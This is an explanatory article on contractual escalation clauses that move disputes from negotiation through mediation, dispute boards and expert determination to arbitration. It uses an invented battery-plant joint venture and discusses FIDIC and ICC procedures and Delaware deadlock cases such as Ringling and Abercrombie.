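# Escalation clauses: how contracts take a deadlock from negotiation to mediation, expert determination and arbitration, and whether a shared AI system could do the same

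## What is an escalation clause, and what does each step in it do?

An escalation clause is a contract term that requires or allows a dispute to go through set steps in a fixed order. Lawyers also call it a multi-tier or tiered clause. The same name can refer to an unrelated term that raises a contract price with inflation. *The pros and cons of multi-tiered/escalating dispute resolution clauses* (2026), a drafting bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes the typical sequence as direct negotiation, then non-binding mediation, then binding arbitration. Other clauses add steps in between.

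The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation that runs one of the main arbitration institutions, publishes a short two-step model clause. In the version in ICC's *Effective Conflict Management* (2023), the parties must first take any dispute to mediation under ICC's rules. If they have not settled it within 45 days of the request for mediation, or another period they agree in writing, one or more arbitrators settle it for good. The wording of the deadlines and triggers matters a lot, and it affects whether a court will enforce the early steps.

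These clauses suit long-running contracts whose parties must keep working together during a dispute. Jones noted in *Dealing with Multi-Tiered Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) that they were spreading, especially in international construction. A building dispute may first go to the project's engineer or architect for a preliminary decision within a fixed time, according to CLIC's *Staged dispute resolution (multi-tiered clauses)*, a page on Hong Kong's public legal information site. Joint ventures (businesses owned by two or more companies), energy projects and outsourcing deals also use them.

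Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Drafting multi-tiered dispute resolution clauses* (2021) advises fitting the steps to the contract. Builders need someone to establish the facts quickly, so a dispute board or an expert serves them better than a duty to negotiate. Partners in a joint venture or a long service contract have a relationship to protect, so negotiation or mediation suits them. For a single delivery of goods, a plain arbitration clause may be enough.

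### An invented example

Suppose that companies A and B each own half of a plant that makes powder for battery cathodes. Each appoints three of the six directors, and nobody has a casting vote. They disagree about three things:

- Next year's budget, which is a business question. A wants to spend $60 million and add a production line. B wants to spend $40 million and wait to see whether demand holds up.
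- A kiln that B built for the plant, which raises a technical question. The specification allows 20 parts per million of metal impurities in the powder. A's laboratory measures 26 and B's measures 17.
- B's promise of exclusivity, which is a legal question. B promised not to compete with the plant, and has since bought a minority stake in a rival. A calls that competing, and B says it is only an investment.

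The directors vote three to three on the budget. This is a deadlock, a disagreement between parties of equal power that neither can end by outvoting the other. The directors can also tie over the kiln and the exclusivity promise, but an engineer could test the powder and a lawyer could read the promise, while nobody can look up the correct budget in the contract.

### The steps

Negotiation comes first and involves no outsider. The managers of A and B who deal with the plant every day meet and try to reach terms. Either side can stop whenever it likes, and nothing changes unless both agree.

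Executive negotiation is negotiation between more senior people. Peter and Pfisterer (2017) list it among the tools for these clauses as "management escalation". The National Academies' *Resolving Construction Disputes* (2024) describes a version used by US state transport departments, which call it an issue resolution ladder. Staff who cannot resolve an issue pass it up one level at a time until someone resolves it or the top level reaches an impasse. The aim is to settle each issue at the lowest possible level, before it affects cost or schedule. Arizona's department sets up its ladder at a workshop at the start of the project, before any disputes arise. In the joint venture, the budget might go from the plant managers to the two finance directors and then to the chief executives, who have the authority to trade it against something else.

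In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties negotiate but has no power to decide the dispute. The Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution in London (CEDR, 2025) surveyed 461 British mediators and found that a typical case took 14.7 hours of the mediator's time. The mediator spent about four of those hours reading, two talking to the parties beforehand, seven on the day of the mediation and the rest on follow-up. A mediator can also help the parties consider matters outside the dispute. B might accept the larger budget if A agreed to share the cost of refitting the kiln, which no judge could order. If the parties sign a settlement, it binds them as a contract does. If they don't, the dispute remains unresolved, though each side may better understand what the other wants.

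A dispute board is a standing panel, common in construction, that advises on disputes or provisionally decides them while the work goes on. It usually has three members, chosen jointly by the owner and the contractor, according to the *Dispute Board FAQs* of the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation (DRBF), which promotes the method. The members read monthly progress reports and attend quarterly meetings, so they know the project before the first dispute reaches them. Their hearings are short, informal and held on the site, mostly without lawyers. ConsensusDocs (2021), a publisher of standard American construction contracts, distinguishes review boards, which only recommend, from adjudication boards, whose decisions the parties must carry out within a set time. Some boards can do either. A party that rejects a binding decision can normally take the dispute to arbitration, but must comply in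 the meantime.

*Dispute boards resolving construction disputes in real time* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2012) quotes Cyril Chern, an adviser to another body that promotes the boards, as saying that nearly all disputes before a working board end within 90 days, at a cost of about 2% of the sum in dispute. Because these figures are old and come from an advocate, it is safer to treat them as what a good board can achieve than as an average.

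In expert determination, a specialist appointed under the contract decides a defined question, such as whether the kiln's powder meets the specification. An expert witness at a trial, by contrast, only gives evidence. The decision binds the parties because they agreed that it would. Mills (2025), in *Effective dispute resolution*, describes a process that often relies on documents alone, with no hearing or witnesses. It works best for narrow technical questions. The parties can challenge the decision on few grounds, typically fraud or, where the clause allows it, manifest error, meaning a mistake so obvious that it leaves no room for difference of opinion. If the loser ignores the decision, the winner may have to sue on the contract to enforce it, which loses some of the time saved.

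Arbitration is a private trial. One or three arbitrators read the parties' arguments, order them to disclose documents, hear witnesses under cross-examination and issue an award, which courts enforce much like a judgment. Most countries have signed a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, that obliges their courts to enforce foreign awards. Arbitrators usually have legal training, and many are former judges. An institution often administers the case. One such institution is the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), which is not a state court despite its name. Its arbitrators charge £250 to £650 an hour, according to the LCIA's *Facts and Figures* (2024).

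Litigation means going to a state court. It is generally the only step that needs no consent, because a court's power comes from the state. A clause normally ends in either arbitration or litigation, and companies that trade across borders often choose arbitration.

The table sets the steps side by side. The time and cost figures include figures for 2025 from ICC (2026).

| Step | Who decides | Does the result bind? | What it rests on | How a party can challenge it | Typical time and cost |
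| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation | The parties | Only if they sign a settlement | Agreement | As with any contract, for example for fraud or duress | As long as the parties allow; staff time |
| Executive negotiation | The parties' senior managers | Only if they sign a settlement | Agreement | As with any contract | As long as the clause allows; senior staff time |
| Mediation | The parties, with a neutral's help | Only if they sign a settlement | Agreement | As with any contract | Usually one day of meetings. Average mediator's fee in CEDR's survey: £1,597 (less experienced) or £4,044 (more experienced). Average cost at ICC: US$34,000; median US$25,900 |
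| Dispute board | The board, or the parties if it only recommends | A recommendation does not; a decision does, until a tribunal or court replaces it | Contract | By taking the dispute to arbitration or court | Under 90 days per dispute, on Chern's figure. Cost over the whole project, according to DRBF: 0.05% to 0.25% of the final construction cost |
| Expert determination | The expert | Yes, unless the parties agreed otherwise | Contract | On very few grounds, such as fraud or, if the clause allows, manifest error | Usually quicker than arbitration and often cheaper, according to Mills |
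| Arbitration | The tribunal | Yes | Agreement, backed by statute | On narrow statutory grounds, such as unfair procedure or a tribunal exceeding its powers; usually not for mistakes of fact or law | Median at LCIA: 20 months and US$117,653 in tribunal and institution charges. Duration at ICC: median 23 months, average 27 |
| Litigation | A judge | Yes | Statute and the authority of the state | By appeal | Varies widely by country and court |

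These figures do not all measure the same thing. The LCIA's US$117,653 excludes the fees of lawyers and expert witnesses, which generally cost the parties far more than the tribunal does. LCIA claims under US$1 million took about 12 months, while those above US$100 million took almost three years. Both institutions count only cases that reached a final award. In 2025 the parties withdrew 346 ICC cases before that point, compared with 444 final awards, so the 27-month figure covers only disputes that the parties did not settle along the way.

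The mediation costs also exclude the parties' own lawyers, and the ICC average is based on few cases, since the ICC confirmed or appointed only 23 mediators that year. Still, the gap between a day of meetings and most of two years is too large for these limitations to explain.

Dispute boards fit the comparison worst, because the owner and the contractor pay for a panel for the whole life of the project, even if they never have a dispute. If the battery plant cost $400 million to build, a board at DRBF's rates would cost between $200,000 and $1 million, which is more than the tribunal in a median LCIA case. The two sides usually split the bill. The National Academies call the cost negligible compared with that of the project, which is fair for a highway but would be less so for a small contract.

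### Why the steps come in this order

Broadly, the steps run from cheap ones that leave the parties in control to expensive ones that guarantee an answer. ICC observes that a dispute usually costs less when the parties settle it, alone or with a neutral's help, than when they hand the decision to someone else. A diagram in its guide arranges the methods by who controls the outcome, from the parties to a third party. While A and B are negotiating, they can trade concessions on the budget and the kiln, or postpone both. Once the dispute goes to a tribunal, they get whatever ruling the contract and the evidence support, which may be one that neither wanted.

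The cheap steps can end without settling anything. Nobody has to agree in a mediation, so a clause that stopped there could leave the deadlock in place. This is why, as Peter and Pfisterer explain, each step takes up what the previous one left unresolved, and a court or tribunal normally makes the final decision. ICC argues that even when an early step fails, the parties come out of it understanding the dispute better, which can make the arbitration more focused. That is plausible, though ICC sells these services, and a party that gains from delay can use every extra step to stall.

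The early steps in an escalation clause help the parties agree, while the later ones impose a result. One way to tell them apart is whether one party can leave alone. A party can leave mediation this way but not expert determination, as UPOV's *What is Expert Determination?* points out in explaining the rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization (UPOV is the international body for plant breeders' rights). Ashurst's *Tiered dispute resolution clauses*, a law firm guide, makes the same division, noting that negotiation and mediation commonly accompany arbitration or litigation, whereas parties often use expert determination as a complete procedure. Dispute boards can be of either kind, depending on whether the contract lets them decide or only recommend.

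Before the break, B can refuse the $60 million budget for as long as it likes, and the worst outcome is that nothing gets settled. After it, an outsider can impose that budget on B. A company that would let an independent chemist rule on 20 parts per million may be much less willing to let a stranger choose how much it invests next year.

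## How does a clause move a dispute from one step to the next?

In most disputes, one party is content to stay at the current step, so an escalation clause has to let the other party move the dispute on alone. CLIC lists what the clause should state for each early step: when the step begins, who must take part, how long it lasts, what happens if somebody refuses, how to tell objectively that it is over, and when a party may start arbitration.

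### Starting and ending a step

Many clauses apply to any dispute connected with the contract but don't define "dispute". A reluctant party can then argue that nobody had yet disagreed when the notice was sent, so the steps never began. It can also object later if the dispute grows. If A complains in March about impure powder and by autumn also wants compensation for lost sales, B can argue that the claim for lost sales never went through the early steps.

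The International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC) publishes *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017), a standard form for projects that the employer designs and a contractor builds. FIDIC (2022) tightened the form's definition of a dispute. A dispute now normally exists when a party has made a claim, the project's engineer has rejected some or all of it, and either side has given formal notice of dissatisfaction. Each of these events produces a dated document, except when the claim counts as rejected because the engineer let the time limit pass.

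A joint venture has no project engineer, so the time limit usually starts when one party gives written notice. The model clause in *Multi-Step*, from the American dispute resolution institute CPR, allows a party to give notice of anything the two sides have not resolved in the normal course of business. Executives from both sides must then meet within 30 days, or another period the parties choose. They must have authority to settle and rank above the people who run the contract day to day. Rank matters because a plant manager who chose the kiln may find it hard to admit it was a bad choice.

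Downey and Devereux (2024), in *Jumping Through (Enforceable) Hoops*, describe a clause whose participants were badly chosen. In a contract to redevelop a children's hospital, disputes with the builder, Kajima, went first to a committee. Its members came from the hospital trust and Children's Ark, the company that had hired Kajima, and Kajima had no express right to appear. The committee had 10 days to try to resolve a dispute but needed 10 days' notice to meet, so its time could run out before it met.

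Both sides need to be able to work out when a deadline falls. If the parties have agreed in advance to mediate under ICC's rules, proceedings start on the day ICC's centre receives the request, according to ICC's *Mediation procedure*. Without such an agreement, mediation starts only if the other side accepts within 15 days or any extra time the centre allows. The clause in WIPO's *Drafting Efficient Dispute Resolution Clauses* also lets a party go on to arbitration without waiting for the deadline if the other fails to take part in the mediation.

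Someone must also be able to choose the neutral if the parties cannot agree, because a party that prefers delay can reject every name. The Singapore International Mediation Centre's *Mediation Rules* (2023) allow the centre to appoint a mediator if the parties have not agreed on one within 10 days. A contract in Law Insider's database gives CEDR a similar power. If the parties still disagree about the mediator or the procedure 14 days after the notice, CEDR decides at either party's request, and the mediation must start within 28 days of the notice.

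The last step, arbitration or a court, has to be open to either party without fresh consent from the other.

### While the dispute is pending

Early steps take time, and a party must sue within the limitation period, which is often several years for a breach of contract. In the hospital case, Children's Ark was running out of time, so it went to court and asked for a pause to complete the committee step. Kajima objected that the committee had to come before any court case. The objection failed because the courts found the committee step too vague to enforce, but Children's Ark had to fight two rounds of litigation about it. A contract can avoid this problem by stopping the limitation period from running during the early steps. Under FIDIC's form, referring a dispute to the board interrupts the limitation period unless the law forbids this.

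Some problems cannot wait for a mediator. If B were about to give the plant's confidential recipe to the rival it has invested in, A would need a court order within days. SIMC's *Model Clause* therefore preserves each party's right to ask a court or tribunal for interim relief, a temporary order that protects a party's position until someone decides the dispute.

The contract also needs an interim rule for what the parties must or must not do while the dispute is pending. In construction, the usual rule is that work continues. FIDIC requires both sides to keep performing while the board considers a dispute, and starting an arbitration does not change their duties. If the board orders the employer to pay, the money is due immediately, even if the employer intends to challenge the decision in arbitration. If the board has reasonable grounds to think the contractor could not repay the money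 after losing the arbitration, it can require the contractor to provide security.

An interim rule nearly always favors one side. Joint venture contracts often keep the last approved budget in force until the directors agree on a new one, which helps whoever wants to spend less.

Confidentiality encourages the parties to make offers. B might privately concede that its laboratory's test was poor, but not if A could repeat this to an arbitrator. SIMC's rules bar the parties from using what they said in the mediation in later proceedings, unless the law requires it, and normally keep the mediator from testifying. Department of Justice Canada's *DR Model Clauses and Agreements* gives negotiation similar protection by making the discussions confidential and "without prejudice", meaning neither side can treat an offer as an admission. By contrast, FIDIC lets the parties put a dispute board's formal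 decision before the arbitrators as evidence.

The parties usually split the neutral's fee equally, but a party that refuses to pay its half can delay the process. SIMC may end a mediation when a payment is more than 14 days late, but it lets either party pay the other's share. A FIDIC board need not issue its decision while a member's invoice is overdue.

### FIDIC's sequence for construction

The contractor or employer first sends the engineer a claim, with full details due within 84 days of when it knew, or should have known, of the event behind the claim. The engineer then consults both sides. Each later stage has a time limit, and the form sets out what happens if nobody acts in time.

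| Stage | Time limit | If the time runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer helps the parties look for agreement | 42 days from the detailed claim | The engineer goes on to decide |
| The engineer decides | 42 days | The claim counts as rejected |
| A dissatisfied party gives notice | 28 days | The engineer's decision becomes final |
| A party refers the dispute to the board | 42 days from the notice | The notice lapses |
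| The board decides | 84 days from the referral | Either party may give notice of dissatisfaction |
| A dissatisfied party gives notice | 28 days | The board's decision becomes final |
| The parties try to settle | 28 days from the notice | Either party may start ICC arbitration |

As the last column shows, silence doesn't leave a dispute stuck. If the engineer or the board stays silent, the dispute can move to the next step, and a party that stays silent loses the right to object.

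If everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody extends a deadline, arbitration opens 294 days after the detailed claim, or 378 days after the event. The board's decision comes sooner, within 238 days of the detailed claim, and binds both sides immediately. A party gains little by defying it, because the other can take the failure to comply directly to arbitration. The arbitrators can order compliance quickly and leave the underlying dispute for later. When they reach that dispute, they can reopen any decision that has not become final, and the parties may bring new evidence and arguments.

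The attempt to settle is the weakest step. Both sides must try, but arbitration can begin on the twenty-eighth day after the notice, whether or not they have used the time to talk.

The board exists because of doubts about the engineer, who decided disputes before they went to arbitration under FIDIC's older forms. FIDIC recounts that lawyers and the World Bank questioned whether someone paid by the employer could be impartial. In the early 1990s the Bank began requiring borrowers who used the form to replace the engineer's decision with an independent board, which at that time could only make recommendations. The current form still has the engineer decide first, presumably because the engineer already knows the work, but either party can then take the matter to the board.

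### Singapore's arbitration with a pause for mediation

Under a protocol between the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) and SIMC, the arbitration begins before the mediation. Lawyers call the arrangement arb-med-arb. The protocol, which SIMC prints with its mediation rules, works as follows:

1. One party files a notice of arbitration with SIAC, and SIAC tells SIMC within four working days.
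2. The other party responds, and SIAC puts the tribunal in place.
3. The tribunal pauses the arbitration, and SIAC sends the case file to SIMC.
4. The parties mediate for up to eight weeks, unless SIAC's registrar extends the time. The arbitration's own deadlines stop running.
5. If the parties settle, they can ask the tribunal to record the terms as a consent award. If they don't, the arbitration resumes for whatever remains in dispute.

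SIAC (2025) attaches the protocol, with the same eight-week limit, to its current arbitration rules.

Starting with the arbitration solves several problems. Filing normally stops the limitation period, so a party can mediate without risking its claim. The parties don't have to argue about whether the mediation has ended, because the registrar tells the tribunal to resume. The tribunal can also record a settlement as a consent award, which is easier to enforce abroad than an ordinary contract.

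The main drawback is cost. Parties who agreed to the protocol in their contract pay deposits for both procedures near the beginning, and they need a tribunal even if they settle a few weeks later. The eight weeks also start only when SIMC has the file, so going to mediation and back takes longer than that. The protocol is probably worth paying for in a large claim against a company with assets in several countries, but an expert would be cheaper for the kiln dispute.

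### ICC's two ways of adding mediation

The ICC clause described earlier, which requires 45 days of mediation before arbitration, is Clause D in ICC's set. Clause C also obliges the parties to take a dispute to mediation, but starting the mediation does not prevent a party from starting an arbitration (ICC 2014). ICC (2024) adds that the parties need not finish the mediation or wait for any set period before starting arbitration, which is also the default under ICC's mediation rules.

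Clause D gives the mediator 45 days before arbitration can start, but a party can also use that time to delay. Under Clause C, a claimant can request mediation and arbitration on the same day and pursue both at once. This protects the claimant if a limitation period is running, but both companies may then be paying arbitration lawyers during the mediation.

### Sending different questions to different people

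A clause with a single sequence makes every dispute follow the same steps, including disputes that gain nothing from them. The 2022 amendments to FIDIC's form let some disputes skip the engineer. The contractor can go straight to the board if the employer fails to pay interest on a late payment within 28 days of a request. Either party can also do so if they disagree about whether one of them was entitled to terminate the contract. An engineer's technical judgment would not help much with either question.

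Other contracts divide disputes by subject, sending technical questions to an expert and the rest to arbitrators. Arbitration can also serve as a fallback after an expert or a dispute board, according to ICC's *Arbitration Clause*. The Channel Tunnel contract had an expert step before arbitration, and Aceris Law's *Multi-Tiered Dispute Resolution Clauses* (2024) reports that the English courts held it binding.

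When a contract divides disputes by subject, the parties can also disagree about which route applies. In the kiln dispute, the two laboratories disagree, and a chemist can measure the powder. Suppose B also says that the limit of 20 parts per million applies to the average of a month's output, while A says that every batch must pass. A lawyer then has to work out what the limit applies to. If B expected to lose on the measurement, it would have good reason to call the whole dispute legal and send it to arbitrators for two years.

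Careful drafting can limit the damage. The parties can give the expert a short list of questions instead of everything "technical", state who decides whether a question is on the list, and let the expert keep working while that is disputed. In the kiln dispute, the chemist could report results both for each batch and for the monthly average, and leave the arbitrators to choose between the two readings of the contract. A claim would be harder to split if the measurement and the legal meaning depended on each other, and a single tribunal that hears its own expert witnesses may then be the better choice.

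### The battery plant's disputes, with dates

Suppose A and B borrow most of their time limits from these published texts. Their chief executives have 30 days from the notice to meet and negotiate, and the step ends then even if they have not met. A chemist then decides whether the powder meets the specification. If the companies cannot agree on a chemist within 14 days, ICC's centre picks one, who has 60 days to decide. The budget and the exclusivity promise go to ICC mediation for 45 days. After that, arbitrators can decide the exclusivity question, but the contract gives nobody the power to set a budget.

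| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March 2027 | A gives B written notice of all three disputes |
| 24 March | The chief executives meet and settle nothing |
| 31 March | The negotiation step ends |
| 1 April | A proposes a chemist for the kiln and files a request for mediation of the other two disputes |
| 15 April | The companies have not agreed on a chemist, so A asks ICC's centre to choose |
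| 29 April | The centre appoints a chemist |
| 16 May | The 45 days of mediation end without a settlement |
| 17 May | A starts an arbitration over exclusivity |
| 28 June | The chemist finds 23 parts per million in every batch, so the powder fails the specification and B must repair the kiln |
| April 2029 | The arbitrators issue their award on exclusivity, if the case takes ICC's median of 23 months |

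The kiln dispute takes 119 days from notice to decision. The exclusivity dispute takes more than two years, but the early steps take only 11 weeks of that.

Without the 30-day limit on negotiation, B would control the timetable. Its chief executive could offer a date in June, then ask to postpone it until new sales figures arrive. Every later date in the table depends on when negotiation ends, so A would no longer know when it may call for a chemist or file for mediation. If A went ahead anyway, B could argue that A had moved too soon, but while A waited, B would keep its stake in the rival and the kiln would keep running unrepaired.

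If the clause no longer names an appointing body, the process stalls on 15 April, when B turns down every chemist A suggests and nobody has the power to choose one. Many arbitration statutes let a court appoint a missing arbitrator, but an expert's role depends on the contract alone, so A may have to persuade a court to repair the clause.

FIDIC's 1999 form ran into this problem. According to Pinsent Masons' *How the FIDIC Red Book handles enforcing dispute adjudication board decisions*, parties commonly failed to agree on who would appoint the board, and the process broke down. In a 2014 Swiss case that Aceris Law describes, the board still did not exist two years after the claimant announced its intention to use one, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court allowed the claimant to do without it. If the contract contains a working method of appointment, a court may require the parties to use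 it. Howard Kennedy's *Table of FIDIC cases* (2025) records that in 2024 the Supreme Court of India directed a party to use the form's procedure for appointing a board member.

FIDIC has since closed most of the gap. If the parties cannot agree on a dispute board member or on the fee, FIDIC's president or the president's nominee now appoints the member and sets the terms. A party cannot block this by refusing to sign, because the contract treats the agreement with the new member as signed. If a dispute arises when there is no board, either party can go directly to arbitration.

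Even a clause that sets every date can make a party miss the deadline for bringing its claim. Suppose A's right to sue over B's purchase of the rival stake expires on 30 April 2027. The mediation period runs until 16 May, so A would lose its claim by following the contract, unless the contract or the law suspended the limitation period. Clause C or the Singapore protocol would have let A file for arbitration in time. A could also ask B to sign a standstill agreement, which would suspend the limitation period, but B has little reason to agree.

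The budget doesn't appear in the table after 16 May. If last year's figure was $42 million, the interim rule keeps the plant running on that sum, which is close to the $40 million B wanted. B loses little by waiting indefinitely, while A has no further step to take.

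## Can an outsider settle a business disagreement that has no legal answer?

Arbitrators normally apply existing rights, such as A's right to hold B to its exclusivity promise. In the budget dispute, neither company has a right to its own figure, and neither breaks the contract by voting against the other's.

Labor law distinguishes two kinds of arbitration. In rights arbitration, a union and an employer disagree about what their current agreement means, for example whether it entitles a nurse to extra pay for a night shift, and the arbitrator interprets it. In interest arbitration, they cannot agree on the terms of their next contract, so the arbitrator sets them. Many American states forbid police officers and firefighters to strike and use interest arbitration instead. The statutes usually list what the arbitrator must weigh, such as pay in comparable cities and what the employer can afford.

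The exclusivity and kiln disputes are about rights, while the budget dispute is about interests. It is also harder to settle than most wage disputes. An arbitrator setting firefighters' wages can look up what a nearby city pays, but probably no other plant is similar enough to show what this one should spend.

Courts have sometimes refused to let commercial arbitrators decide questions that are not about legal rights. In *In re the Arbitration between Burkin & Katz*, a New York appeals court in the 1950s removed four questions from an arbitration between the owners of a small company, saying that "it is impossible to run a business through arbitrators". Justice Breitel agreed for the narrower reason that the arbitration statute then covered only disputes a court could have decided, and nobody had shown that these questions qualified. New York's current statute, in New York State Senate's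 *Effect of arbitration agreement* (2014), no longer has that limit and makes an arbitration agreement enforceable whether or not a court could have heard the dispute.

The clause still has to cover the question. The contracts in *In re the Arbitration between Katz & Burkin* required a unanimous vote to sell certain land, and the court held that a general arbitration clause did not override that requirement. If A and B's contract requires both of them to approve the budget and sends "disputes" to arbitration, B could likewise argue that the arbitration clause does not override the need for B's approval.

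### Ringling: a decider who could not carry out the decision

The classic American case on breaking a deadlock this way is *Ringling Bros.-Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows Inc. v. Ringling*, in which Pearson (1947) gave the opinion of the Delaware Supreme Court. Edith Ringling and Aubrey Haley each held 315 of the circus company's 1,000 shares, and John Ringling North held the other 370. They elected seven directors by cumulative voting, which gives each share one vote per seat and lets the holder concentrate those votes on a few candidates. Each woman had 2,205 votes, enough to elect two directors. Together they had 4,410, or 882 for each of five candidates. North's 2,590 votes came to about 863 for each of three, so the women could take five seats if they cooperated.

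In 1941 they agreed to consult each other and vote together for ten years. If they could not agree, Karl Loos, a lawyer who advised them both, would make a binding decision. Loos was to aim for good management of the company, with family members taking part as far as their experience and ability justified.

They elected five directors each year from 1943 to 1945. In 1946 they agreed on four candidates (themselves, Mrs. Ringling's son Robert and Mrs. Haley's husband James) but not on a fifth. Mrs. Ringling called on Loos, who directed both women to vote to adjourn the meeting for 60 days. James Haley, who was voting for his wife because she was ill, voted against adjourning, and so did North. The chairman ruled that the adjournment had carried, but the meeting went on to the election anyway. Loos then told the women to divide their votes to elect the four and Dunn, a sitting director. Mrs.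 Ringling complied, but James Haley gave all his wife's votes to her and himself.

| Candidate | Votes if both women had obeyed Loos | Votes as cast | Votes the court counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edith Ringling | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| Robert Ringling | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| Aubrey Haley | 882 | 1,103 | 0 |
| James Haley | 882 | 1,102 | 0 |
| Dunn | 882 | 441 | 441 |
| Woods (North's candidate) | 864 | 864 | 864 |
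| North | 863 | 863 | 863 |
| Griffin (North's candidate) | 863 | 863 | 863 |

Dunn lost the last seat to Griffin on the votes as cast, but the chairman declared Dunn elected anyway. Both men tried to vote at the directors' meeting that followed, and Mrs. Ringling went to court.

The Supreme Court upheld the agreement. Shareholders may generally vote as they like, even on a whim, so they may also promise each other how they will vote, and such a promise can reasonably include a way to break ties. Mrs. Haley had therefore broken a valid contract. The judges noted that Loos could not enforce his decisions, which took effect only if at least one of the women wanted them to.

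The lower court had ruled that the agreement implicitly let the willing party cast the other's votes as Loos directed, and had ordered a new election. The Supreme Court found no such right in the agreement. It refused to count Mrs. Haley's votes but counted North's, since he had never signed the agreement. That seated three directors from North's list and three from Mrs. Ringling's, and left the seventh seat empty. Mrs. Ringling had won the case, but the board was evenly split instead of having the five-to-two majority that Loos had planned.

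Loos could only give instructions, so either party could defeat the plan by disobeying him on the day of the vote. A better agreement would have included an irrevocable proxy, which lets someone else cast a shareholder's votes and which the shareholder cannot withdraw. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* allows such a proxy if its holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. Loos had no obvious stake in either, so it would have been safer for each woman to give her proxy to the other.

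### Abercrombie: directors must use their own judgment

Directors normally approve a company's budget, and they have less freedom than shareholders to promise their votes. American Independent Oil Company had 15 directors. In 1950 six shareholders, who together held more than half the shares and had chosen eight of the directors, formed a bloc. They said they wanted to keep Phillips Petroleum, the largest shareholder, from taking control. They made those eight directors their agents and gave them their voting rights. Any seven agents could decide how the whole bloc voted its shares, and if seven could not agree, a disinterested arbitrator would decide. The agreement set up a similar procedure for the agents' votes as directors.

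In December 1954 two of the eight sided with the other directors, and the bloc lost a board vote nine to six. Phillips and two other shareholders outside the bloc asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to declare the agreement invalid. Seitz (1956), in *Abercrombie v. Davies*, struck down the part about directors. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business, and this agreement could make directors vote against their best judgment because an arbitrator told them to. Seitz upheld the part about shareholders and found its arbitration provision as reasonable as the one in *Ringling*.

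The bloc lost that part too on appeal. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (Southerland, 1957), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the whole agreement was an illegal voting trust. In a voting trust, shareholders hand their votes to trustees. The statute required them to file a copy of the agreement where other shareholders could inspect it, and the bloc had not done so. This decided the case, so the court did not rule on the directors.

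The two cases left drafters in an awkward position. The Ringling agreement was valid but had no way to carry out a decision. The oil company's agreement had one, using irrevocable proxies and share certificates held by a bank, but these helped make it an illegal trust.

Delaware has since made it easier to bring in an outsider by agreement:

- The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* lets a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, transfer board powers to other people. The certificate can also give some directors more votes than others.
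- A company with no more than 30 shareholders can choose to become a close corporation if it restricts share transfers and makes no public offering. Under the Delaware Code's *Close Corporations; Special Provisions*, holders of a majority of its voting shares can then make an agreement that limits the directors' discretion, and the subchapter expressly protects agreements to arbitrate. The shareholders who sign take on the directors' liability for whatever the agreement controls.
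- Since August 2024, the Delaware Code's *Powers* has let a company promise its shareholders that it will take specified actions, or that it will first get a particular person's consent.

The 2024 change followed Delaware Court of Chancery rulings against a shareholder agreement at the investment bank Moelis. The legislature authorized agreements of that type, but the change did not apply to lawsuits already under way (DLA Piper, 2026). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the challenge had come too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026). The court did not decide whether the agreement had taken too much power from the board (Business Law Today, *Current Month (January 2026)*, 2026).

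If the battery plant were a Delaware company, A and B could therefore let an outsider set its budget, most safely by providing for this in the certificate or by making the company a close corporation. The 2024 provision seems broad enough to cover a promise to adopt whatever budget an outsider chooses, though it does not mention arbitrators. To avoid Loos's problem, the contract should make the outsider's figure the approved budget as soon as the decision arrives, with no further vote.

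### Giving the outsider something to decide

An outsider with legal authority to decide what a plant should spend next year still has to invent a strategy for the plant. The contract can narrow the question by stating a standard, limiting the choice to two final proposals, or setting a formula.

A standard for the battery plant might read: "The decider shall approve a new production line if its expected returns exceed its cost at a discount rate of 10%." Suppose the line accounts for the whole $20 million difference between the two budgets. It would earn $5 million a year for eight years if demand holds up, and $2 million a year if it does not. At 10%, those earnings are worth $26.7 million or $10.7 million today, so the line either gains $6.7 million or loses $9.3 million. It meets the standard if demand has more than about a 58% chance of holding up, and a market analyst could give a reasoned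 opinion on whether it does.

This standard is based only on the average outcome, so it leaves out B's caution. B may be unable to afford its share of a $9.3 million loss even when the odds are good. The companies could add a cap on what either must contribute, though they are unlikely to think of everything that might matter. A loose standard, such as "good management" in the Ringling agreement, lets the decider consider almost anything but gives little guidance.

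With final proposals, A and B would each submit a complete budget on the same day, and the decider would have to adopt one of them unchanged. Labor lawyers call this final-offer arbitration, and it also affects how the parties bargain beforehand. The decider only has to compare A's $60 million budget with B's $40 million budget, not design a new one. But the best plan might be to spend $46 million, preparing the site now and ordering the machinery once customers commit, and the decider cannot choose that plan unless A or B proposes it. The decider still needs some basis for preferring one budget, so this method works better when the contract also states a standard.

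A formula needs hardly any judgment to apply. The contract could set each budget at last year's figure plus inflation, and add $20 million for the line once customers have signed orders for 90% of the plant's capacity over the next two years. If last year's budget was $42 million and inflation was 3%, the new budget would be $43.3 million without the orders and $63.3 million with them. An accountant could apply this rule, but it makes no allowance for anything the drafters failed to foresee. If battery makers were switching to a different cathode material, the budget could still include $20 million for a line that makes the old one.

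The parties can also disagree about what goes into the formula. In a ruling published by New York Courts, a lease set the rent on renewal to return 8% of the property's value, excluding improvements the tenant had paid for. When the tenant first renewed, in 1982, the parties had the property appraised as the lease required, but the landlord then disputed the amount for those improvements. At the battery plant, B might argue that a customer's letter of intent is not a signed order. That would at least be a question about what the contract means, which arbitrators are used to answering.

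A and B would have to agree on any of these terms early, before they know which of them the terms will favor. By March 2027, B knows that a deadlock keeps spending close to the figure it wants, so it has little reason to sign.

### Whether an outsider should decide at all

New York judges disagreed about whether arbitrators could settle a business dispute between Vogel and Lewis, who each owned half of a moving and storage company. The company had a five-year lease on its warehouse and an option to buy the building for $175,000. Lewis wanted the company to buy, but Vogel, who was also one of the landlord's owners, voted against it, so Lewis demanded arbitration. Stevens, writing for the majority in *In re the Arbitration between Vogel & Lewis*, allowed it because the company might not survive losing its premises and the arbitrators would have to make only a single decision, not go on managing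 the business.

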